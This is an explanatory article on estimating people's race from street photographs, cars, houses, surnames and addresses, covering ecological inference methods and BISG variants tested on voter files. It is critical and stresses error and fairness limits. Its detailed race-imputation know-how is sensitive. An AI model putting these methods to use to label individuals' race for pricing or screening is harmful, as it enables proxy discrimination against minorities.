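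The population test used 150 areas and a score from 0 to 9.9. The models' estimates were off by 2.0 to 2.7 points on average. The median score of the five nearest areas gave a smaller error. Data without images also matched or beat the photographs for house prices, road damage and dropped kerbs. The photographs did better for identifying the type and use of buildings, and for counting the floors of low buildings.

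Tan argues from this that photographs are most useful when they show the feature being estimated and existing records are poor. Neither condition holds well for race in the United States, because pictures of houses and parked cars don't show it and the census covers the whole country in great detail. None of the studies described here ran his comparison on racial shares, but the strong effect of nearby tracts in Chicago suggests that census figures from the surrounding area would be hard to improve on.

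Tan also reviewed 33 studies that predicted facts about buildings from street images. None had compared its model with a prediction based only on location or on neighbouring buildings, so high scores in this field have often not been tested against a strong baseline.

Vision-language models can also draw on what they learned about real places from their training text. Tan gives the example of a model that predicts high house prices for a street because it recognises Manhattan. Similarly, a model that recognises Chicago's South Side could report that the area is mostly Black based on its training text, using the photograph only to identify the place. Its answer might be correct, but it would be no more current than that text, and this approach would not work for places that few people write about. When Tan added a written record that contradicted the picture, the models' answers usually moved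 towards the record.

### What the photographs pick up

If a street scene does not show race, the estimates must rely on things that correlate with race, most obviously money. The car features that predicted racial shares in the 2017 study also predicted median household income, with a correlation of 0.82 across cities. Housing and public investment matter too, and they differ between racial groups largely because of past policy. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, used openly racist criteria to grade neighbourhoods for lending risk from A to D. Its maps steered investment away from areas with many minority residents.

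Yang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Neighborhood Racial and Ethnic Composition and Historical Redlining*, measured how far these differences show up in pictures. They used data from 164 million Street View images, in which neural networks had detected features such as run-down buildings and greenery. For each of about 59,000 urban tracts, they calculated the share of images that contained each feature, then compared three kinds of tract. Tracts counted as predominantly White if they were at least 60% White and no minority group reached 20%. They counted as predominantly Black if they were at least half Black and no other group reached 20%. The study defined the third kind similarly for other minorities, such as Hispanic or Asian residents.

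The last two columns of the table show the percentage-point difference from predominantly White tracts, adjusted for income, education, home ownership and other social factors. The third column shows how much tracts vary in general.

| Feature | Average share of images | Standard deviation | Predominantly Black | Predominantly another minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-down building | 25% | 12 | under +1 | +6 |
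| Green space | 86% | 15 | −2 | −11 |
| Crosswalk | 4% | 5 | +1 | +2 |
| Home other than a single-family house | 30% | 24 | +6 | +17 |
| Single-lane road | 68% | 15 | +4 | −4 |

The differences are real but mostly small compared with the variation between tracts. Predominantly Black tracts have two points less green space than predominantly White ones, while the standard deviation across all tracts is 15 points. Many Black tracts are therefore greener than many White ones, and an analyst could infer very little about a tract's residents from its green space alone. The gaps for other minorities are wider, at about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation for run-down buildings, green space and housing type.

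These figures probably understate what a prediction model could use. Yang and colleagues adjusted for income and home ownership, which removed much of the difference that a model would exploit. The raw gaps were generally larger. A model can also combine many weak signals, as the one with 88 car features did.

The old lending grades also left a visible trace. Tracts graded D had 11 points less green space than those graded A and 18 points more housing other than single-family homes, again after adjustment. *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar search for the legacy of these maps using GPT-4o, a vision-language model. The researchers averaged the model's readings of 19,480 Street View images over 1,145 block groups, and its estimates of poverty and tree cover broadly agreed with official figures.

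Satellite images pick up the same conditions. *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place* (2026) grouped parts of Washington, DC, by how they looked from above. In one group, which included Ivy City and Trinidad, 84% of residents were not White, 21% were below the poverty line, 74% of homes were rented and 36% of households had no vehicle. A model that tells this group apart from the rest of the city could be responding to any of these facts.

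This makes the errors somewhat predictable. The model has less useful evidence where race and wealth don't follow the usual pattern. It is likely to overestimate the White share of a prosperous Black suburb with new cars and large gardens, and to underestimate it in a poor White district of rented flats. An analyst using these estimates to study whether prosperous Black areas get worse services would miss the neighbourhoods the study is about. Cultural taste in cars may reduce these errors, since people don't choose Buicks or Hondas on price alone, but the 2017 study did not report errors separately for rich and poor areas.

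### Gaps in the pictures

Street View is a commercial service, and its cars photograph some places more often than others. Yang and colleagues note that images tend to be more plentiful where the market is larger. They suggest this might explain why Black neighbourhoods differed so little from White ones in their data, contrary to earlier studies. The age of the latest images also varies with a neighbourhood's population density, income and racial composition. A model's estimates will be more out of date for any group whose neighbourhoods have older pictures.

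Researchers' choices add to the gaps. The 2017 study covered only fairly large cities and the leading towns of small states, so it contained almost nothing about rural America. Its 20-kilometre square left out the edges of sprawling cities such as Houston. It also dropped any area with fewer than 50 detected cars or fewer than 500 residents. *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* likewise excludes block groups with fewer than ten usable images.

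Counting cars misses households that do not own one, which make up more than a third of households in the Washington neighbourhoods above. It also misses cars parked in garages, and it counts the cars of commuters and shoppers towards areas where their owners do not live. In a sample of Street View images that people checked by hand for the 2017 study, about 27% showed no car.

### Moving to another city or year

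A model trained in one place may be less accurate elsewhere, because the same sights may not mean the same thing there. Yang and colleagues found that, after accounting for racial make-up and social factors, 29% of the remaining variation in run-down buildings lay between states, as did 27% of that in green space. A street with little greenery may be a sign of poverty in a rainy state but normal in a desert one, so a model trained in Georgia could misjudge most of Arizona.

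The car-based model transferred between American cities, at least well enough to rank them. Most later tests have been easier. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on randomly chosen tracts from the same city, so nearly every test tract had close neighbours in the training data. Zhang and colleagues held out communities rather than whole cities in their main test. Tan points out that random splits make a model look better than it would in a new area. Only four of the 33 studies he reviewed kept training and test areas geographically separate.

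Adding training data from a second city does not always improve predictions. When Huang and colleagues added New York to the training data, the average R² for Chicago across six social measures rose from 0.613 to 0.627. Adding Chicago to New York's data lowered New York's average slightly, from 0.524 to 0.518.

Predictions from images are more accurate in some cities than in others, so accuracy in one city is a poor guide to accuracy in another. In *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) predicted income, health, crime and travel, but not race, from satellite images of six metropolitan areas. Even with a separate model for each area, the best-performing image data gave an R² for travel habits of about 0.53 in Seattle and 0.15 in Houston.

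The same researchers fitted and tested their models within each year, and found that accuracy hardly changed from 2020 to 2023. This suggests that a model can be rebuilt each year with about equal success, given new official figures to learn from, but not whether a model from 2020 still works in 2023.

The car-based method would probably be less reliable on newer photographs. The 2017 catalogue stops at model year 2014, so the network would have to classify every newer car as an older one that looks similar. Oldsmobile, one of the makes associated with Black neighbourhoods, built its last car in 2004, and fewer remain on the road each year. In the companion paper, Gebru and colleagues call a large number of Teslas a strong sign of a wealthy neighbourhood. That inference was safer when Tesla sold only expensive models.

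Buildings change more slowly than cars. If new residents of another race move into the same houses, the street may look the same for years, so photographs are slow to show a change that a census table also misses.

Retraining on recent figures would fix much of this, but it requires current racial data for at least some of the neighbourhoods. In the United States, those data come from the same survey that the photographs were meant to supplement. In a country such as France, which publishes no racial counts, an analyst would have to use a model trained abroad and would have no official figures to check it against.

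## Testing whether a neighbourhood estimate applies to one resident

Gebru and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people of Asian descent are more likely to drive Asian cars, and call this "a result we observe here as well". They cannot establish this from their own data, because they observed only that neighbourhoods with more Hondas have more Asian residents. That could also be true if those residents' White neighbours owned the Hondas.

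In social science, *ecological inference* means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups or areas. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a relation between area averages also holds for individuals.

### Robinson's correlations

The standard warning against using correlations between areas to draw conclusions about individuals comes from Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Robinson used the 1930 census, which recorded race, birthplace and literacy for 97 million people aged ten or over, to calculate each correlation across individuals and again across areas.

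| Correlation between | Being Black and being illiterate | Being born abroad and being illiterate |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| The 48 states | 0.773 | −0.526 |
| The nine census divisions | 0.946 | −0.619 |

Across the nine divisions, the Black share of the population predicted the illiteracy rate almost perfectly. But race was a poor guide to whether a given person could read, because about 84% of Black people were literate, compared with 97% of White people. Guessing a person's race from their illiteracy would have worked no better, because 61% of illiterate people were White.

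Averages hide this variation by reducing each division to a single point, which doesn't show that most Black people were literate. They also mix the effect of race with the effect of place. In the Middle Atlantic states, illiteracy rates were almost the same for Black people (3.7%) and White people (3.5%), but most Black Americans lived in the South, where illiteracy was much more common.

For birthplace, the correlation with illiteracy even changes sign between individuals and divisions. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States (10% against 3%), but most had settled in the North and West, where the native-born were more literate than in the South. Divisions with many immigrants therefore had low illiteracy overall.

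Robinson gave an equation connecting the correlations, which can be rearranged as

r = η₁η₂ · r(areas) + √(1 − η₁²) · √(1 − η₂²) · r(within),

where r is the correlation between individuals, r(areas) the correlation between areas, and r(within) the average correlation between individuals inside the same area. The two η values measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by area, from 0 if every area has the same share to 1 if each area is all one thing or all the other. Clustering is usually far from complete, so the area correlation gets a small weight. The correlation within areas gets a larger weight, and area totals contain no information about it. For birthplace, the first term was negative, but the second was positive and larger.

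Robinson concluded that area correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. According to Harvard Medical School, researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health who later reanalysed his data did not dispute his calculations but thought that others had overinterpreted them. Illiteracy differed between the South and the Middle Atlantic, and area figures are the right evidence for that difference.

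### One make of car in two areas

Inferring a driver's race from their car has the same problem. Suppose an analyst counts the cars of one make in each of two areas with 100 residents. Each car belongs to one resident, and nobody owns two.

| | Area A | Area B | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 20 | 80 | 100 of 200 |
| Cars of this make | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Fewest possible Black owners | 0 | 20 | 20 |
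| Most possible Black owners | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The make tracks the Black share perfectly, with one car for every two Black residents in both areas, but the totals do not show who owns the cars. In Area A, all ten owners could be Black, or none could be. In Area B, only 20 residents are not Black, so at least 20 of the 40 owners must be Black. Across both areas, between 20 and 50 of the 50 owners are Black, or 40% to 100%. Since 50% of all residents are Black, an owner could even be slightly less likely to be Black than a resident picked at random.

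Duncan and Davis published this reasoning in 1953, and it is now known as the method of bounds. For an area with N residents, B of them Black, and T owners,

max(0, T − (N − B)) ≤ Black owners ≤ min(B, T).

There cannot be more Black owners than Black residents or than owners, and any owners left over once everyone else has a car must be Black. The analyst applies the formula to each area and adds up the results. These three distributions of the cars all fit the totals:

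| Who owns the cars | Black owners in A and B | Black share of owners | Correlation between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Black residents | 10 and 40 | 100% | 0.58 |
| Equal rates for all races within each area | 2 and 32 | 68% | 0.21 |
| As many other residents as possible | 0 and 20 | 40% | −0.12 |

The correlation across the areas is 1 in every row. In the middle row, knowing that someone owns the car doesn't improve a prediction based on their address, because an owner in Area B is 80% likely to be Black, the same as any other resident there.

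The bounds depend only on the totals being accurate, and they are narrower when areas are more uniform. If the analyst had only the combined figures for A and B, anywhere from none to all of the owners could be Black. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) applied the method to 250 voting precincts in Philadelphia. Turnout among non-Hispanic residents had to be between 29.5% and 36.5%, a usefully narrow range. For Hispanic residents, who were a small minority in most precincts, it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 43.7%.

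### Goodman's regression

The statistician Leo Goodman, also writing in 1953, offered a way to get one figure instead of a range. He assumed that each group behaves the same way in every area. If X is an area's Black share and T the share of its residents who own the make, then

T = bX + w(1 − X),

where b is the ownership rate among Black residents and w the rate among everyone else. With many areas, the analyst finds the b and w that fit best. With two, they can be solved exactly:

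0.10 = 0.2b + 0.8w
0.40 = 0.8b + 0.2w

The solution is b = 50% and w = 0%. Goodman's method therefore estimates that every owner is Black, which is the top of the possible range, although the totals fit the 68% case equally well.

The assumption can be relaxed a little to let rates differ between areas, as long as the differences are unrelated to the areas' racial make-up and population. Even this weaker assumption often fails, because people who live among many members of another group may differ from people who don't. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give the example of George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama who ran for president in 1968. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with large Black populations, so a regression would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey of the former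 Confederate states, 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him. His support came from White voters, and it was stronger where more of their neighbours were Black. In neighbouring South Carolina, the county figures happened to suggest the correct conclusion, that White voters favoured him more than Black voters did.

Goodman's regression can also give impossible answers. If Area B had 50 cars of the make instead of 40, the equations would put ownership among non-Black residents at −3%. King saw this happen while consulting for Ohio in a 1994 federal trial over its legislative districts. The plaintiffs' expert used a version of the method, which the US Supreme Court had accepted for such cases in 1986. He estimated what share of Black voters had supported Black Democrats running against White Republicans, and 13 of his 23 estimates were above 100%, including one of 109.63%.

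Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that an impossible figure can arise by chance, even if the assumption is true, when few areas are close to all Black, because the regression line then has to extend far beyond the data. A plausible figure can still be wrong, as the 50% and 0% in the car example may both be.

### King's method

King combined the regression with the bounds. For each area, he first found every pair of rates that fits its totals. In Area A, between 0% and 50% of Black residents may own the make, and as that rate rises, the rate among other residents falls from 12.5% to zero. In Area B, the rate among Black residents is between 25% and 50%, and as it rises, the rate among other residents falls from 100% to zero. On a graph with one rate on each axis, each area's possible pairs form a straight line.

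King then assumes that the true pairs cluster around a common centre, following a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. The method estimates the distribution's five parameters (two averages, two spreads and a correlation) from all the areas together, so a real application needs far more than two areas. It then estimates which points on each area's line are most likely, giving more weight to those near the centre of the cluster. It produces a figure and a margin of error for each area and for the whole population, and every figure lies between 0% and 100%.

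In its basic form, the method assumes that the rates form a single cluster of this shape, that their averages do not depend on an area's racial make-up, and that areas are otherwise independent of one another. Kuriwaki and McCartan rewrite the model as a regression to show that it needs the same key assumption as Goodman's. Cutting off the distribution prevents impossible estimates, but the estimates can still be inaccurate.

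In the car example, the lines for both areas pass through the point where 50% of Black residents and 0% of other residents own the make. If more areas followed the same pattern, their lines would pass through it too, and King's basic method would give that point as its estimate. Both methods would estimate that only Black residents owned the make even if ownership depended only on the area, with a rate of 10% for every racial group in A and 40% for every racial group in B.

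### The dispute over King's method

King was aware of this danger and offered diagnostic checks and extensions that let the rates vary with racial make-up. He also argued that the method often stays accurate when its assumptions fail. The statistician David Freedman and his colleagues disputed this in a 1998 review and again in *Rejoinder to King* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 2009). In the rejoinder, they argue that area totals generally cannot reveal how subgroups behave, and that King's diagnostics do not distinguish cases where his method works from cases where it fails. In their tests, his method was no better than ordinary regression.

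The most accurate method in those tests was a *neighbourhood model*, which assumes that race makes no difference to behaviour within an area. It would give 68% in the car example. King objects that if the model holds for one set of boundaries, it generally cannot hold for another set drawn across the same streets. The model also contradicts decades of surveys showing that Black and White Americans vote differently. He accepts that it is sometimes more accurate than Goodman's regression, but says it was far off in most of his own data.

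In a direct reply to his critics, *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, King (1999) accused them of misunderstanding his approach and their own results, and of refusing to share their data and software. He defended the method more generally in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, part of a later exchange with geographers. He argued that all statistical inference uses known facts and assumptions to learn about unknown facts, so ecological inference is not unusual in relying on a model. Adding the bounds is unlikely to make an estimate worse, because the information they provide is certainly true. He conceded that how well the method withstands false assumptions depends on the data, and said that he meant to offer "a" solution rather than "the" solution.

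King has a good case for using the bounds, but it does not answer the objection to choosing a single figure within them. Tests on records where the true figures are known are more informative. Kuriwaki and McCartan ran one on 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file lists both race and party. They gave each method only the totals for the state's 2,465 precincts. The voter file showed that 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54.3 percentage points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points, because its estimate of Democratic registration was about 12 points too high for Black voters and six too low for White voters.

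Part of the problem was that only 17 precincts were more than 90% Black, and the people who live in such places have a large influence on the estimate for all Black voters. In a simulation, Kuriwaki and McCartan added one unusual precinct to 20 ordinary ones. The true rate for the group rose only from 51% to 53%, but the regression's estimate was then more than 40 percentage points too high. If car ownership followed the same pattern as party registration, these methods would exaggerate how strongly a car's make indicates its owner's race.

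Adding other facts about each area can reduce the error. When Kuriwaki and McCartan allowed for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city or university, the error in the racial gap fell by six points. The method then requires only that rates be unrelated to racial make-up among areas similar in these respects. But if the added facts predict racial make-up too well, little variation in it is left to estimate from. For the Wallace vote, adding an obvious candidate, the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860, would make the estimates unstable because it is so closely tied to the Black share in 1968.

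The newer paper *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* also returns to reporting bounds rather than a single figure. Its method allows a group's rate to rise or fall steadily with an area's racial make-up. The paper tests this method on 8,430 datasets with known answers. In 1997, King found only 49 comparisons of estimates with known answers in the entire literature.

### When an area's share is a person's probability

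If an analyst picks a resident of Area B by lot, there is an 80% chance that this person is Black. This step is sound, and it needs no theory of how people behave, because the census has counted 80 Black residents out of 100. Difficulties begin when the analyst uses something else about the person, such as a car, and has only separate totals for race and for cars. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an owner is Black = odds for any resident × (ownership rate among Black residents ÷ rate among others).

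The odds that any resident of Area B is Black start at 4 to 1, or 80%. If race makes no difference to ownership there, the ratio of Black residents' ownership rate to other residents' is 1, and the chance stays at 80%. If 25% of Black residents own the make and all other residents do, the ratio is one quarter and the chance drops to 50%. If only Black residents own it, the chance for an owner is 100%. The neighbourhood totals are consistent with all three cases. A model trained on differences between neighbourhoods doesn't provide the ratio either, because the ratio depends on differences between residents of the same neighbourhood.

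A model may associate large gardens with White neighbourhoods, but this does not show that the owner of the largest garden in Area B is more likely than other residents to be White. An analyst would need to know whether White residents of Area B tend to have larger gardens than Black residents.

Applying an area's share to people selected in some other way fails for the same reason. The ratio here is the rate at which Black residents apply for a loan, vote or visit a clinic, divided by the rate among other residents. Loan applicants can be more likely to be White than their neighbours, as the mortgage data discussed earlier suggest, and so can voters. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a Census Bureau estimate that in 1968 turnout among registered voters in the South was 10 percentage points lower for Black voters than for White voters. In a county with that gap, the Black share of registered voters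 would be higher than the Black share of votes cast.

The bounds are little help when few people are selected, because any group of up to 20 applicants from Area B could contain no Black people. The odds show how much selection would overturn a prediction. For an applicant's chance of being Black to fall to 50%, other residents would have to apply at nine times the rate that Black residents do in an area that is 90% Black, four times in one that is 80% Black, and one and a half times in one that is 60% Black. A difference of one and a half times is quite plausible, so majority labels are easiest to overturn in mixed areas.

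The best remedy is to ask some of the people concerned their race. King recommends combining area totals with surveys, because even a fairly small survey can replace assumptions that can't be tested using the totals. Suppose a lender could lawfully ask 100 randomly chosen applicants their race, and all of them answered. If 80% of all its applicants were Black, the survey's estimate would be within about eight percentage points of that figure 95% of the time. The lender could then check whether the racial shares of its applicants' neighbourhoods add up to the right total for the applicants themselves.

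### Houses linked to their residents' accidents

*Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk* (Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński, 2019) linked photographs of Polish drivers' addresses to claims on their own motor policies, so it did not have to infer individual outcomes from area averages. The study used a random sample of 20,000 policies from one insurer. The data included each policyholder's address, the number of property-damage claims made under the policy between 2013 and 2015, and the insurer's forecast of those claims.

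Human annotators, rather than a computer-vision model, assessed each house from satellite and street images. They recorded its type, age and condition, the apparent wealth of its residents, and the kind and density of the buildings around it. Six annotators assessed a shared set of 500 addresses. Four of them agreed with one another moderately well, and these four annotated the rest.

The researchers then tested whether these features predicted claims beyond what the insurer already knew, including the driver's characteristics, the car, past claims and the ZIP code zone, and five of the seven did. They measured accuracy with a Gini coefficient, which here is higher when a model ranks policyholders by risk more accurately. Adding the features raised the average coefficient from 38.2% to 40.1%. The insurer's own variables had added about eight points to a model without any of them, so a gain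 of nearly two points from looking at houses is substantial.

The improvement in the insurer's forecast is also uncertain. Claims are rare, at about five per 100 policies a year, and the model with no variables scored from 20% to 38% depending on which policies were in the test sample. The features improved the forecast in 18 of 20 resampling trials, but these trials reused the same 20,000 policies, so they are not independent confirmations. The result may not hold for another insurer or country.

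Robinson's objection mostly does not apply to this study. The insurer's zones assume that people in the same area drive alike, whereas Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński compared houses within a ZIP code and matched each to its own resident's claims. If people in one kind of house had more accidents, that was a fact about those policyholders and not about their neighbours. (The features that describe surrounding buildings are still facts about the area.)

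A prediction based on individual data can still be unfair. The researchers warn that a house can be a proxy for ethnicity or religion, which some jurisdictions bar insurers from using to set prices. Suppose an ethnic minority lives mostly in one type of building whose residents make more claims on average. An insurer that charges more for that type of building will charge the minority more, including its careful drivers, without recording anyone's ethnicity. More accurate claims data would not remove this effect. The researchers did not measure the effect or test whether the photographs reveal anyone's race.

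### What a test of individual race prediction would need

None of the street-photograph studies described here tested whether it could predict an individual's race. Those that estimated race checked their estimates only against figures for areas. The Polish study did use outcomes for individuals, but these were accident claims.

A proper test would apply the Polish study's design to race. Researchers would need photographs of many homes and the self-reported race of a known resident of each. Voter files from states such as North Carolina could supply the addresses and races, though registered voters are not a random sample of residents. Researchers would also have to test the model in cities that were not in its training data.

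A model could get a high overall score just by identifying the neighbourhood, so the researchers would have to compare it with the block's census table, whose majority guess is right for about 77% of people. The most informative comparison would be for people outside their block's largest group, for whom the table is right at most about 16% of the time. If a model clearly beat that figure while matching the table's accuracy for everyone else, it would show that the house itself provides some information about its resident.

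## Adding names to the address, and checking who is misclassified

Neighbourhood totals cannot show whether Black residents own a particular make of car more often than other residents do. Analysts can link surnames to race directly, because the Census Bureau collects each person's name and race on the same form. For each sufficiently common surname, the Bureau publishes the racial mix of everyone in the country who has it. BISG combines those figures with the racial mix of the person's area.

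### The formula

Let R be a person's race, S their surname and G the area they live in. By Bayes' rule,

P(R = r | S = s, G = g) ∝ P(R = r | S = s) × P(G = g | R = r, S = s),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The surname table supplies the first factor. No public table supplies the second, which is the chance that, for example, a Black person named Johnson lives in a particular county. BISG replaces it with the chance that any Black person lives there:

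P(R = r | S = s, G = g) ∝ P(R = r | S = s) × P(G = g | R = r).

The new factor is N(r, g) / N(r), the number of group members in the area divided by the group's national population. The analyst calculates the product for every group, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 100%. *Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, Olivella and Rosenman, 2022) gives an equivalent version that starts from the area's racial shares and multiplies each group's share by the surname's frequency in that group.

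### Mary Johnson of Essex County

*Testing racial predictions with BISG*, a July 2026 blog post by Online College Math Teacher, applies the formula to an imaginary customer named Mary Johnson, who lives in Essex County, New Jersey. The calculation uses wru, a free software package, and adds one piece of evidence at a time.

| Evidence | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
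| Surname | 54.4% | 34.4% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| Surname and county | 17.7% | 73.9% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Surname, county and first name | 24.8% | 71.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Based on her surname alone, the odds that Mary Johnson is Black rather than White are 0.63 to 1. Adding that she lives in Essex County raises the odds to 4.2 to 1. The published figures imply that a Black American is about 6.6 times as likely as a White American to live in that county.

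Her first name shifts the estimate the other way, towards White. The change from the second row to the third implies that Mary is about 1.45 times as common among White people as among Black people, which cuts the odds that she is Black rather than White to 2.9 to 1. But her chance of being Black falls by only two percentage points, because the name also makes it much less likely that she is Hispanic or belongs to the "Other" group. Most of the increase in her chance of being White comes from those two groups.

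Essex County is a coarse area to use because it contains both Newark and some mostly White suburbs. With data from one of those suburbs alone, the formula would give a very different result for a Mary Johnson who lived there.

### Surnames that cluster within a racial group

Replacing the second factor is valid only if surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, so each surname must make up the same share of a racial group in every area. Goodman's regression requires the same kind of constancy for cars.

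Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and tend to live in different places, but the tables count them all as Asian. In some areas most people named Santos may be Hispanic, while in others many are Brazilian Americans, whom the census classifies as non-Hispanic White.

Suppose a country consists of two towns, each with 1,000 Asian and 9,000 White residents. In the first town, the Asian residents are mostly Chinese and Korean, and 60 of them are named Lee. In the second, they are mostly Indian, and none are named Lee. Each town also has 18 White residents named Lee. BISG uses the national frequency of the surname, which is 3% among Asian people and 0.2% among White people, so it predicts 30 Asian and 18 White Lees in each town. It therefore gives every Lee a 63% chance of being Asian.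 This is calibrated for the country as a whole, but the true share of Lees who are Asian is 77% in the first town and zero in the second.

Greengard and Gelman designed their calibrated version of BISG to reduce this error. They use *raking*, which means repeatedly rescaling a table until its totals match known ones. Their table has an entry for each combination of race, surname and area. Its totals must match the census for race by surname and race by area, and voter files for the number of people with each surname in each area, which standard BISG does not use.

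The correction can be large. A post on Gelman's blog, *all the little decisions we have to make* (2025), compares the two methods for people named Lee in Washington State. In Spokane County, where 2% of residents are Asian, standard BISG gives someone named Lee a 27% chance of being Asian or Pacific Islander, while the calibrated version gives 11%. Washington does not record race when people register to vote, so we can't tell from this example which figure is more accurate. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, say that raking only partially relaxes the independence assumption.

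### First names and faulty census counts

The last step of the Mary Johnson example comes from Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), a variant of BISG that Ioan Voicu published in 2018. It multiplies the BISG product by P(F = f | R = r), the share of each racial group with that first name. Adding first names helps most where surnames are uninformative. *LSTM+Geo with xgBoost Filtering* (Chalavadi, Pastor and Leitch, 2025) summarises Voicu's test on 279,000 mortgage applications, in which first names raised the correlation between predicted and reported race from 0.71 to 0.75 for Black applicants, and from 0.82 to 0.84 on average.

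BIFSG also treats first name and surname as unrelated within a group. A Muhammad Khan and a Muhammad Smith probably have different backgrounds, but BIFSG can capture this difference only through what each surname shows separately from the first name.

For years, a suitable table of first names was hard to find. Voicu's table came from mortgage applicants, who tend to be older and Whiter than the population. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2022) provides a much larger one, with about a million first names compiled from the voter files of six Southern states. The Census Bureau published its own for the first time in April 2026, covering 53,616 first names that at least 100 people had in the 2020 census.

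Another variant, fully Bayesian BISG (fBISG), deals with errors in the area table, especially zeros that rule out a resident's true race. Standard BISG multiplies by these zeros, so if the table shows no Hispanic people in an area, a resident named Gutiérrez gets zero probability of being Hispanic, even though the surname is distinctively Hispanic. Imai and colleagues compared voters in six Southern states in 2020 and 2021 with the 2010 census and found that nearly a million lived on a block where the census had counted nobody of their race. This was true of 1% of White voters, 4% of Black voters, 5% of Hispanic voters and 20% of Asian voters. The census was ten years old by then, so these figures are probably close to the worst case.

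fBISG treats the published counts as imperfect evidence of who lives on the block. The software draws a race for each person from the current probabilities, updates its estimate of the block's make-up to reflect those draws, and repeats the process many times. A zero in the census table then makes a group unlikely without ruling it out, and a resident named Gutiérrez is evidence that the count was wrong. The same approach can absorb some of the noise that the Bureau adds to protect privacy. Together with larger name lists, it improved classification accuracy by about 14% on average across five racial groups, and by 26% for Asian voters.

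### Names missing from the census list

The 2020 surname table lists 156,620 names, each shared by at least 100 people, and leaves out about one American in ten. For those people, the usual software substitutes the national racial mix, so the surname cancels out of the formula and the prediction equals the area's racial shares.

Minorities are more likely to have surnames that aren't on the surname list. Dasanaike and Imai sampled two million voters from North Carolina and Florida and found that 12% had an unlisted surname. They give the figure for Hispanic voters as 10% to 12% in their introduction, but the counts in their table imply about 30%, compared with 19% of Asian voters and 10% of White voters. Compound surnames are one reason. For example, Martinez-Vega isn't on the list, so standard BISG would treat someone with that name in a mostly White tract as probably White.

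Embedding-powered BISG (eBISG) estimates the racial mix for surnames missing from the list. A language model converts each name into an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for names with similar spelling or origin. A neural network learns from the listed surnames how embeddings relate to racial mix, then predicts the mix for unlisted ones. The analyst puts the result into the usual formula. Another version learns from the full names of two million voters in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina, so it can pick up combinations of first name and surname that BIFSG misses.

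The researchers tested both versions on the other two states. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG's estimate of the Hispanic share of a tract was off by 12.2 percentage points on average. The surname version reduced this error to 9.6 points and the full-name version to 3.0. Across all voters, the average error fell only from 4.5 to 4.0 points, because most surnames were already on the list. Neither version improved the estimates for American Indians much.

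List-powered BISG (ℓBISG; Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) needs no table of race by name. It starts with a list of typical names for each group, which an expert or a large language model can write. A model then learns what the names on each list have in common and sorts all names into clusters. The clusters cannot serve as racial predictions on their own. For example, the language model's list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

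The racial information comes from geography. For each cluster, the method uses the equation

share of an area's people with such names = Σ (rate of such names in group r) × (group r's share of the area),

and finds the rates that best fit all the areas. This is Goodman's regression with names in place of car ownership, extended to several groups. It fails if a group's naming habits differ from place to place, but standard BISG has that weakness already. Chasalow and colleagues report accuracy close to that of BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina. They also tested the method where BISG's tables do not exist, such as on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 census and religious sects in Lebanon.

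### Testing the predictions on voter files

Analysts can check all these methods against the Southern voter files by hiding each voter's self-reported race, predicting it from the rest of the record, and comparing the two. The names used to train the method must come from other people, preferably in another state. Imai and colleagues, for example, excluded each state's voters from the name lists they used to predict race in that state.

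Online College Math Teacher ran a small version of this test on Lee County, Florida. BISG labelled 88% of voters correctly, but labelling everyone White would have been right for 79% of the voters with a known race. The post therefore gives a *balanced accuracy* for each group, which averages the share of group members who receive the label and the share of everyone else who do not. A useless method scores 50%. BISG scored 90% for Hispanic voters, 82% for White voters, 73% for Asian voters, 72% for Black voters and 50% for the rest. If BISG wrongly labelled almost nobody as Black, a score of 72% means it found only about 44% of Black voters.

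Chalavadi and colleagues compared several methods on voters from Florida and North Carolina. Their own method, LSTM+Geo, combines a voter's name with the racial shares and income level of the voter's tract. It reads the name letter by letter using a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network. They also fed its output into XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones.

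| Method | Correct labels | Non-White voters labelled White |
|---|---|---|
| BISG | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| BIFSG | 86.8% | 29.5% |
| LSTM (names only) | 86.4% | 24.6% |
| LSTM+Geo | 88.7% | 19.3% |
| LSTM+Geo with XGBoost | 89.2% | 17.8% |

About two-thirds of the improvement from BISG to LSTM+Geo comes from adding first names with BIFSG, which requires no neural network. The networks also had an advantage because they were trained on 80% of the voters in the same two states and tested on others from those states, while BISG was not trained on voters from either state. The last column is less reliable than the one before it because its BISG and BIFSG figures come from an earlier experiment.

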